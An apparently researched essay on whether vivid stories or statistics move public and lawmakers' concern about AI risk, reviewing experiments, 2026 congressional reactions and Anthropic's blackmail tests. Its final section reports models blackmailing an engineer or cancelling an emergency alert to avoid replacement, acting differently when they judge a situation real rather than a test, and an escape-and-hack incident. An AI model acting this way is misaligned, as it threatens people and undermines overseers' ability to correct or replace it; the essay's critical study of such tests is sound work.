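In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and Noetel tested how identifiable victims affect concern about AI. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each person read one story.

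Concern rose after every story, and it rose 0.06 points more when the story had an identifiable victim than after the statistical version (b = −0.06 for the statistical version, p = .016). The post does not give the response scale, but 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range on a five-point scale and 1% on a seven-point scale.

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect from the p-value without knowing the scale. With 1,794 people, a p-value of .016 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, almost exactly the uncorrected average in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. The effect is very small and was detectable because the sample was large. The post's advice to "make it vivid" is stronger than this effect justifies.

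Ward and Noetel attribute the difference to vividness, because participants who read about one victim rated the story as more vivid. A chart caption in the post reverses this finding, probably by mistake, since the statistical analysis matches the text. But participants were not randomly assigned to find a story vivid, and those who were already alarmed may have rated it as more vivid for that reason.

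The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. Readers' stronger response to it may be reasonable if they were reacting to how bad such an attack would be, but it would be undue influence if they came to think such attacks were more common than deepfakes.

A reader of the original post commented that concern is a good target only if people also learn something true. The person who replied conceded that the outcome was imprecise. Ward and Noetel say they take no position on whether more concern is good.

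Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would help. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. They acknowledge that the story of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They still recommend vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that follows this advice relies on the availability heuristic to produce the misjudgement that Tversky and Kahneman described.

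### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI risk reports argue that frightening predictions of extinction distract from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

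Participants read five headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

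Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first experiment and 0.25 in their third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale. These shifts are larger than the difference between Ward and Noetel's two kinds of story, but Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines with no headlines, while Ward and Noetel compared two versions of a story.

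If the headlines had caused distraction, ratings of immediate harms would have dropped. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18. The second experiment gave some support to the critics, because the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 in the other direction, which could have been due to chance. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

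This is good evidence against the idea that alarm about one risk simply displaces a reader's alarm about another. However, participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a committee with time for two hearings has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, also accepts that the results weigh against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

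### Stories about the reader's own life

A headline about extinction describes what could happen to everyone, so it can be hard to relate to daily life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write about how a policy risk would affect them personally. The paper is about cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, but its method could just as easily be applied to AI risks.

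The system asked about the participant's circumstances and wrote the beginning of a story to fit them. In the science experiment, the story began with the participant learning that the next appointment with a medical specialist was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The system then predicted how this would affect the participant and turned the predictions into a plot. As the participant continued the story, the system suggested the next few words, which the participant could accept or ignore.

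One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject. Another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The figures below are the differences, measured in standard deviations, between people who wrote the personalised story and each comparison group.

| Experiment | Compared with | Risk felt closer | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
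| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attacks (894 people) | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attacks | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Both experiments made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for policy rose much more in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They had also replaced the two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones, which may explain some of the gap. The expert-written story about science was also a poor match, because it was about the benefits of research rather than the harm from cuts. It described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy.

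Among people who knew little about science funding, support rose by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert-written story, while support among those who knew more hardly changed. A newly elected legislator with no background in AI might be affected more than a colleague who had worked on the subject for years.

Such a story would influence participants unduly if it made an attack seem more likely, because an invented story about their commute is no evidence that anyone will attack a satellite. But it can also teach them how many ordinary services depend on satellites, which is a fair reason to want more protection. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured support and closeness but not perceived probability, so their results don't show which of these explains the influence. A personal story poses a further problem for an official, because the effect of a failure on her own family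 is weak evidence of its effect on the public.

### A "Doomsday" packet and a public talk

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied a subtler feature of writing about AI, describing a system as if it were a person. They gave people seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. According to one version, nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while according to the other, nobody understood the mechanisms behind them.

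The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This doesn't rule out an effect from reading such language every day for years.

The researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet to check that one reading session could change anyone's views. It contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in the final sample became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Their views on how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm stayed about the same. The effect on their views about whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive,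 although one would most expect such a packet to change views on that subject.

Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the change in views about society, which means the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This measures how certain the change is, and even a modest change can produce a Bayes factor this large. The analysis compares the same people before and after they read the packet, without subtracting the change in any other group. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, which might account for some of the apparent change. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

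The largest change in any of these AI studies came from a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential risk from AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. A person who made that change would be treating the event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

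A survey can't show whether an evening's discussion deserves that much weight, because that depends on the arguments. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to seem persuaded. The paper suggests that people genuinely updated their beliefs, since those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident. But confidence is weak evidence of this, because the people most misled by the irrelevant stories in Musolff and colleagues' study also tended to be the most confident.

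### Concern, accuracy and real decisions

Most of these experiments asked people how concerned or supportive they felt, and such questions have no correct answer. If a reader's concern rises from 3 to 4 out of 5, she may now be too worried, or she may not have been worried enough before. Even a question that looks more precise can measure two things at once. Hoes and Gilardi realised after their first experiment that a question about what AI was "capable of" might have combined how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so they asked about the two separately in later experiments.

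Researchers could measure accuracy by giving all participants the same test results, such as 12 failures in 1,000 randomly chosen runs, showing half of them a transcript of one failure, and asking everyone to predict the number of failures in the next 1,000 runs. Any gap between the two groups' average predictions would be undue influence from the transcript. Researchers could also ask how much harm one failure could do, since the transcript might have taught readers something about severity.

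The AI experiments may have missed part of the effect because participants read the material and answered questions in the same session. Graeber and colleagues' participants also reacted about equally to stories and statistics at first, but the effect of the statistics faded faster overnight. The difference between Ward and Noetel's two versions might therefore have been larger the next day.

The participants also did not have to make decisions for other people, such as how to divide a budget, or answer to constituents. They were mostly students in the older experiments and paid volunteers from online panels in most of the newer ones. Among officials, a 0.06-point difference in concern could disappear after a conversation with an adviser, or it could be enough to put a bill on the agenda. Experiments with the public cannot show which is more likely.

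## How legislators and officials respond to stories and data

Findings from experiments on the public might not apply to state legislators. Unlike most volunteers, legislators may already have voted on the subject, have a party and a budget to consider, and regularly hear moving stories from lobbyists. They probably tell such stories too. The best way to find out whether the findings apply is to run experiments on legislators and officials.

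Researchers have run several experiments on how legislators and officials respond to stories and data, although only one of those below was about AI. Stories got the attention of busy offices about as well as expert information did. They did worse when officials had to judge a policy, and in one experiment a story made legislators less willing to promote the policies it was written to support.

### Getting a busy office's attention

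*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on AI in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest gave only background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The stories included the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly accused because of facial recognition software, and the growing rivalry between the United States and China.

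Offices that received expert information engaged 28% more often than those that received only background, and offices that received a story engaged 34% more often. Offices counted as engaged if they clicked a link to read more, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Both percentages are relative, so if 10% of the background group had engaged, the figures would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories, a gap that chance could easily produce. The competition and ethics versions did equally well.

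A click shows that someone paid attention, but not that they were persuaded. The person who clicked may have disagreed with everything on the page, and may have been an assistant rather than the legislator. The links also led to different things: a story, a fact sheet or the think tank's own website. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but they did not measure anyone's opinions or votes.

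An AI risk report still benefits from attracting attention, because policymakers may otherwise never read it. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024) cites a study in which policymakers said they read in detail only 27% of what they receive and never get to 35% of it.

Legislators engaged more with both stories and expert information when their legislature had more staff and resources, and when their state had less experience of AI policy. The date of the experiment also matters. In a later study, Schiff and colleagues note that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan and ask whether that will last. If the parties divide over AI, legislators may decide whether to open an email based on who sent it.

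### When the reader already has a position

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested whether a story would win state legislators' support for public spending on childcare in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*. Childcare was a more familiar subject than AI, and most state legislatures had debated it recently. The researchers invited all 7,387 state legislators with a valid email address and analyzed responses from 623 who took part in the last months of 2019.

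One group read no message. Another read a plain argument for subsidies for families, incentives to open affordable childcare places, and incentives to train staff and pay them a living wage. A third group read the same arguments within a story about Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who had just had their second baby and were struggling to find good, affordable childcare. The last group read the plain argument followed by a shorter version of the story.

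The table compares the group that read the full story with two other groups, on scales from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Story compared with no message | Story compared with plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the three policies | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Intention to promote them | −0.36* | −0.24 |
| Agreement with arguments in favour | −0.30 | −0.37* |
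| Agreement with arguments against | +0.42* | +0.49* |

Every difference was unfavorable to the story, but the result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Support for the policies did not fall reliably. Legislators' intention to promote them, for instance by introducing them for debate, did fall, but the drop was barely statistically significant (p = .044). The clearest changes were in beliefs, which Winett and colleagues had not named in advance as a main outcome. Adding the shorter story to the plain argument made no reliable difference.

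The story reduced agreement with the arguments for the policies more among Republicans and fiscal conservatives than among others. Liberals had little room to become more supportive, since they had rated the policies above 6 out of 7 before reading anything.

Members of the same team had tested the same messages on the public that autumn. The story raised support regardless of party, and it worked better than the plain argument among the people least inclined to agree. This is the most direct evidence that findings about the public may not apply to legislators.

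Winett and colleagues suggest several reasons. Legislators who had dealt with childcare before had a record to defend. Partisans may dig in when they feel pushed. People who use stories to advance their own goals may distrust other people's stories. The messages also stressed helping everyone get what they need regardless of where they start, a value that may appeal less to conservatives in a partisan setting. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

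The story may have reminded readers of an objection to the policies. One argument against them was that parents should take responsibility for "the children they chose to have", and a story about a couple with a new baby draws attention to that choice. A story about an AI harm could backfire in the same way. A legislator who reads about a retired teacher sending her savings to a scammer who cloned her grandson's voice may wonder why the teacher didn't hang up and call him.

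The result might also have little to do with legislators. Compared with the plain argument, the story's effects on support and intentions both correspond to a correlation of about −0.08, which is within the range of −0.11 to 0.24 that O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated for a new comparison between a narrative and a non-narrative message. The effects on beliefs were somewhat larger and fell just outside that range. The study used only one story, about one couple, so it can't show whether legislators resist stories in general or disliked this one.

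*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* describes a trial that invited 7,950 elected local officials in early 2022, of whom 331 finished the survey. Each official saw one of four versions of a short brief on how zoning rules could help reduce obesity. The standard version summarised the evidence in plain language. The narrative version followed people in similar situations, one in an area with only single-family houses and one in an area that also allowed other uses. The third version presented the risks through simple comparisons and graphics, and the fourth combined those with the narrative.

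Among officials who saw the standard brief, 58.5% agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% of those who saw the narrative brief. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), even allowing for the half-dozen other ratings the researchers compared. But the two groups were about equally likely to say they would use the brief, with 42% of officials overall saying so.

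The officials may have been right to find the story a weaker reason to act, because a summary of research is stronger evidence that zoning affects obesity than a story about two neighbourhoods is. The story also doesn't seem to have been especially vivid. About a third of officials said their brief had affected them emotionally, with little difference between the versions.

About 92% of officials said local data was important in choosing what to work on, the same share that said this about their constituents' needs and opinions. Officials who valued local data had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief, but this estimate is very imprecise (plausible range 2 to 53). The trial did not vary how much local data the briefs contained, so it does not show that adding local data would help.

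### The size of a result and the quality of the evidence

If officials discount stories as weak evidence, they should respond more to strong evidence. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. Each official read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: rent control, cash assistance, "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws, and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. Strong evidence, which came from several studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed opinions.

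These results do not establish that anecdotes fail to influence officials. The researchers counted both anecdotes and single small studies as weak evidence, so the results do not show which kind officials ignored. The weak message on cash assistance cited a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama, while other weak messages relied on a small study. A news story about a welfare programme is also not necessarily vivid.

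In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported that Danish politicians tended to misread evidence that conflicted with their existing attitudes, and that giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. This is compatible with the findings of Bergan and colleagues if officials follow strong evidence on questions they don't feel strongly about and resist it on others. Bergan and colleagues also found that conservatives were less persuaded by strong evidence for cash assistance.

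"Strong evidence" can also combine several things, such as a larger sample, a better method and perhaps a more impressive result. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) varied these separately in *What policymakers want*. The researchers, from the People Lab at Harvard, surveyed 1,713 employees of American cities and counties in November 2025. Only 2.5% held elected office, and most were lower-level managers or frontline staff. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary programmes, for example to reduce evictions, in tables that listed 15 features chosen at random, and said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

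| Change in the description of the programme | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 points |
| Favourable political circumstances instead of unfavourable ones | +8.9 points |
| Lower cost instead of higher cost | +5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
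| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (not significant) |

Sample size hardly affected the officials' recommendations, although an estimate from 5,000 people is about 16 times as precise as one from 20. The officials also gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. They rated programmes with large effects as better studied, although the size of the effect was unrelated to the method. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect.

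Readers of AI risk reports might do the same. Suppose two laboratories use an identical procedure, and one finds that its agent deletes files in 80% of runs while the other finds 2%. A reader influenced by the halo effect would think the first test more rigorous and pay little attention to whether the 80% came from 10 runs or 10,000. This is an extrapolation, because Spohn and colleagues tested descriptions of benefits, not harms.

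Officials' recommendations also depended on how the effect was stated. In the eviction example, 6% of the imaginary city's renters faced eviction, and a large effect cut this to 4.5%, a fall of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Officials were more than 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or standard deviations. Similarly, a failure rate in an AI report that goes from 1% to 3% has risen by 2 percentage points, or by 200%.

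These results seem to conflict with Bergan's. This may be because his officials read a few sentences in which the strength of the evidence stood out, while Spohn's had to find it in a table with 15 rows. Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported in 2021 that Brazilian municipal officials valued the findings of larger studies more highly, so officials can take sample size into account. Alternatively, Bergan's strong messages may have persuaded people with their conclusions, and the methods behind them may have made little difference.

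### From a survey answer to a decision

Most officials don't answer surveys. Winett and colleagues' final analysis included about 8% of the legislators they invited, and about 4% of the officials in the policy-brief trial finished it. Spohn and colleagues had a response rate of 0.7%. Random assignment makes the comparisons fair among those who answered, but officials who answer a researcher's questionnaire may care more about evidence than their colleagues do. Schiff and Schiff avoided this problem by emailing every office and recording what each one did.

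Officials can say they would recommend a programme without acting on it. In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tracked what governments did. They told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than others to send such letters. Unlike most AI legislation, reminder letters are cheap and few people object to them.

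Adam Zelizer used a design that would suit AI bills better. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who had not. Researchers could repeat this with AI bills and add a case narrative to half of the briefings.

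### A researcher's warning and the reaction in Congress

No experiment has tested how vivid warnings about AI affect members of Congress. The events of September 2026 come closest, but they had no comparison group.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. His thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, but said current models pose relatively little risk.

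*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, though Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. One committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party member, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who had brought the lawmaker such extreme predictions had usually undermined their own credibility.

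The same lawmaker still supported a new committee on AI, so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to learn the subject. A count of members who wanted Congress to act would therefore include at least one who rejected the warning.

Most of the bills that members promoted that week were older than Coxon's thread. The dates below come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

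| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a 269-page draft on AI |
| July 23 | They introduce its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act; Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September 3 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| September 8 | Coxon posts his warning |
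| September 9 | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay calling for slower development |

Gottheimer and Lawler announced their bill a day after the thread, but they justified it with an earlier hacking incident. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Lieu and a colleague had already discussed the proposal for a special House committee with the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before Coxon's post. Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill-switch bill.

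### Testimony, expertise, incidents and the election

Coxon's personal account probably added to the reaction. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) notes that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff at the same companies. A policy adviser told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. Coxon had also given up his shares in Anthropic, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. But the earlier warnings came at quieter times, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to him.

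At that point, members of Congress had read a series of posts, not testimony. Coxon gave formal testimony to the New York City Council on October 5, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was already considering its own AI bills.

The experts' estimates of the danger were not new. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, recalled Elon Musk telling him a year earlier that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10% to 20%. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists had already called for a slowdown before Coxon resigned. A legislator who knew this had little reason to change her estimate of the risk when Hubinger said "above 10%". Coxon, Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher who agreed with them should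 also not count as three independent witnesses, since they had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments.

A larger change would be reasonable for someone who had never heard such an estimate from inside a laboratory. Cruz called the thread "highly concerning" but also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

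The hacking incident was a different kind of evidence because it showed what existing systems had done. During the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped onto the internet in an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents had worked together in the attack. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm's summary from before Coxon's resignation, describes many members of Congress as rushing to pass AI legislation in response to such incidents. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their own bill to test advanced AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" that agents could damage computer systems.

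Their argument stays close to the evidence, because a successful attack shows that agents can carry one out and is a good reason to test them. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of human extinction. Trahan complained both that safety researchers were resigning and that powerful models were "breaking out of their labs". Her statement doesn't show which had affected her more, and she was already working on her bill before either happened.

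The approaching election made it easier for lawmakers to speak about AI but harder for them to act on it. Sanger and Volz report that, until Coxon's warning, many lawmakers had noticed AI only because of public anger about data centres, which had become a campaign issue. After September 11, the House had only four working days left before the November 3 election. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying that passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible".

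Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction.

These influences arrived within about three months and reinforced one another. A weekly count of members' statements on AI since the spring would show whether the rise began with the hack, the scientists' letter or Coxon's thread, but not what members would have said in September if Coxon had resigned without the hack, or if no election had been near.

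### What Congress had done by December

By early December, Congress had passed no law regulating the most advanced models. The leaders who controlled its agenda did not share the alarm. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could police themselves, and President Donald Trump called the danger a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Eleven other bills based on Obernolte and Trahan's draft cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

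Trump and the heads of several AI companies then signed an accord in September, but its commitments are voluntary. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Trahan also began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The November outline would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

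California's governor signed a bill on AI auditors into law the day after Coxon posted the warning. The legislature must have passed the bill beforehand, so the warning cannot have led to it.

The election may affect legislation more than the warning did, because Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement, as of December 4, on what a final law should contain.

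By then a different story was adding to the pressure. AP reports that urgency in Congress grew that week after two hearings about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws. The allegations bear on chip exports and on how far companies can be trusted to police themselves, but they are not evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control. A member who became more worried about that because of Huang would have been unduly influenced.

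## How the AI blackmail test reached legislators, and the dispute over it

More than a year before Jacob Coxon's posts alarmed Congress, members of a House committee questioned Anthropic about a constructed test in which one of its models had tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to expose a fictional colleague's affair. The company's reports, the press coverage and the hearing transcript are public, so anyone can compare what the researchers wrote with what the legislators heard.

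### The test and its results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report. In one test in the report, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied the new system did not.

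The researchers had deliberately left the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The report calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and concludes that the researchers' concerns do not amount to "a major new risk". "Rare" is compatible with the 84% figure because it describes the model's behaviour across many situations, while the 84% is a share of the runs of one scenario.

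In June, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers separately varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal they had given the model, such as serving American interests. They ran each model 100 times in each set-up. The table gives the blackmail rate for six of the models.

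| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 84% reported in May and the 96% reported in June both describe Claude Opus 4, but the 96% comes from a scenario that put more pressure on the model. A reader who saw only the two figures might think the model had become worse. The June result most comparable to the 84% is 86%, because in both cases the new system shared the old one's goals. With 100 runs, a result of 86% is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 91%, a range that includes the May figure.

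Small changes to the instructions changed the rate much more. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In another experiment, they asked it to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. It concluded that it was in a test in 65% of 500 runs, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It concluded that the situation was real in 21% of runs, and blackmailed in 55% of those. Even if it had blackmailed in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate would have been about 30%.

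Anthropic says realistic scenarios might produce more blackmail than artificial ones. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour. Either way, Claude Opus 4 has no single blackmail rate.

The June study discloses that the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and that they knew of no such misbehavior in real use. They also acknowledge that placing the affair right beside the shutdown plan may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because the story seems to have supplied it for a purpose. They write that their research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

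### What the headlines kept

On May 23, Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that the model had only two real options. eWeek's headline, *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, mentions what prompted the threat but not that the company was invented. The article does refer to a fictional engineer and explains that the 84% blackmail rate applied even when the new system shared the model's values.

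The full headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gives the rate as "84% of rollouts". AI researchers use "rollout" to mean one run of a test, but other readers may take it to mean a product launch and conclude that most people who install the model can expect a blackmail threat.

PC Gamer's headline also says that an independent researcher found more strategic deception in the model than in any other it had studied. That finding came from Apollo Research, which had tested an early version. According to Anthropic's safety report, that version had a severe tendency to follow harmful instructions, which later training reduced, and nobody had repeated Apollo's tests on the final model. The headline therefore presents results from two versions of the model as if they came from one.

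A second Fortune article (2025), published on May 27, collected phrases from other headlines, including "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". The word "will" turns what the model did in a special situation into a prediction of what it will do in general. Fortune also asked whether a backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. If so, frightening coverage could leave legislators with less information about the next model.

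These articles show that a careful article can run under a headline that omits its main qualification, and many people read only the headline. There are too few of them to show how most of the press covered the test.

The press also had other findings to choose from. Anthropic's researchers wrote that many of their "most concerning findings" were about early versions' willingness to follow harmful instructions, including requests to plan terrorist attacks. Reporters had a sound reason to lead with the blackmail, since the released model still resorted to it in the test, while training had largely corrected the earlier problem before release. The blackmail also made a better story because it involved a secret, a deadline and a character who seemed to want something.

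### The House hearing in June 2025

On June 25, about five weeks after the safety report came out, the House committee on competition with China held the hearing where Raja Krishnamoorthi played the film clip. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, was a witness. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told the committee about the affair and the planned replacement, and said the model had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios". He added that Anthropic had produced this behaviour in an "extreme experimental situation" and had not yet seen it in the real world.

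Clark kept the most important caveat, but he gave no rate and did not mention that the researchers had left the model no other way to avoid replacement. Omitting the rate made the result sound milder, since "some scenarios" suggests less than 96 runs out of 100, while omitting the restriction made it sound more alarming, since readers could assume the model had more than two choices. He also said that models from every major AI laboratory behave similarly when tested, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail anyone until the researchers changed the prompt, and then did so in 12% of runs.

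At the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Krishnamoorthi asked about a more extreme version, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. He described an AI named Alex that "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that the models "sometimes" take such actions in extreme, edge-case scenarios. Krishnamoorthi said the answer was therefore yes, and Clark agreed.

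Answering yes was accurate but left out most of the result. In the June study, Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in almost none. Anthropic had called this scenario "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then raised the blackmail test. He stressed that it was an experiment, but was unsure which company's model it involved and said the target was the "chief engineer". He was troubled by the idea that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked whether he should be worried, and if not, why not.

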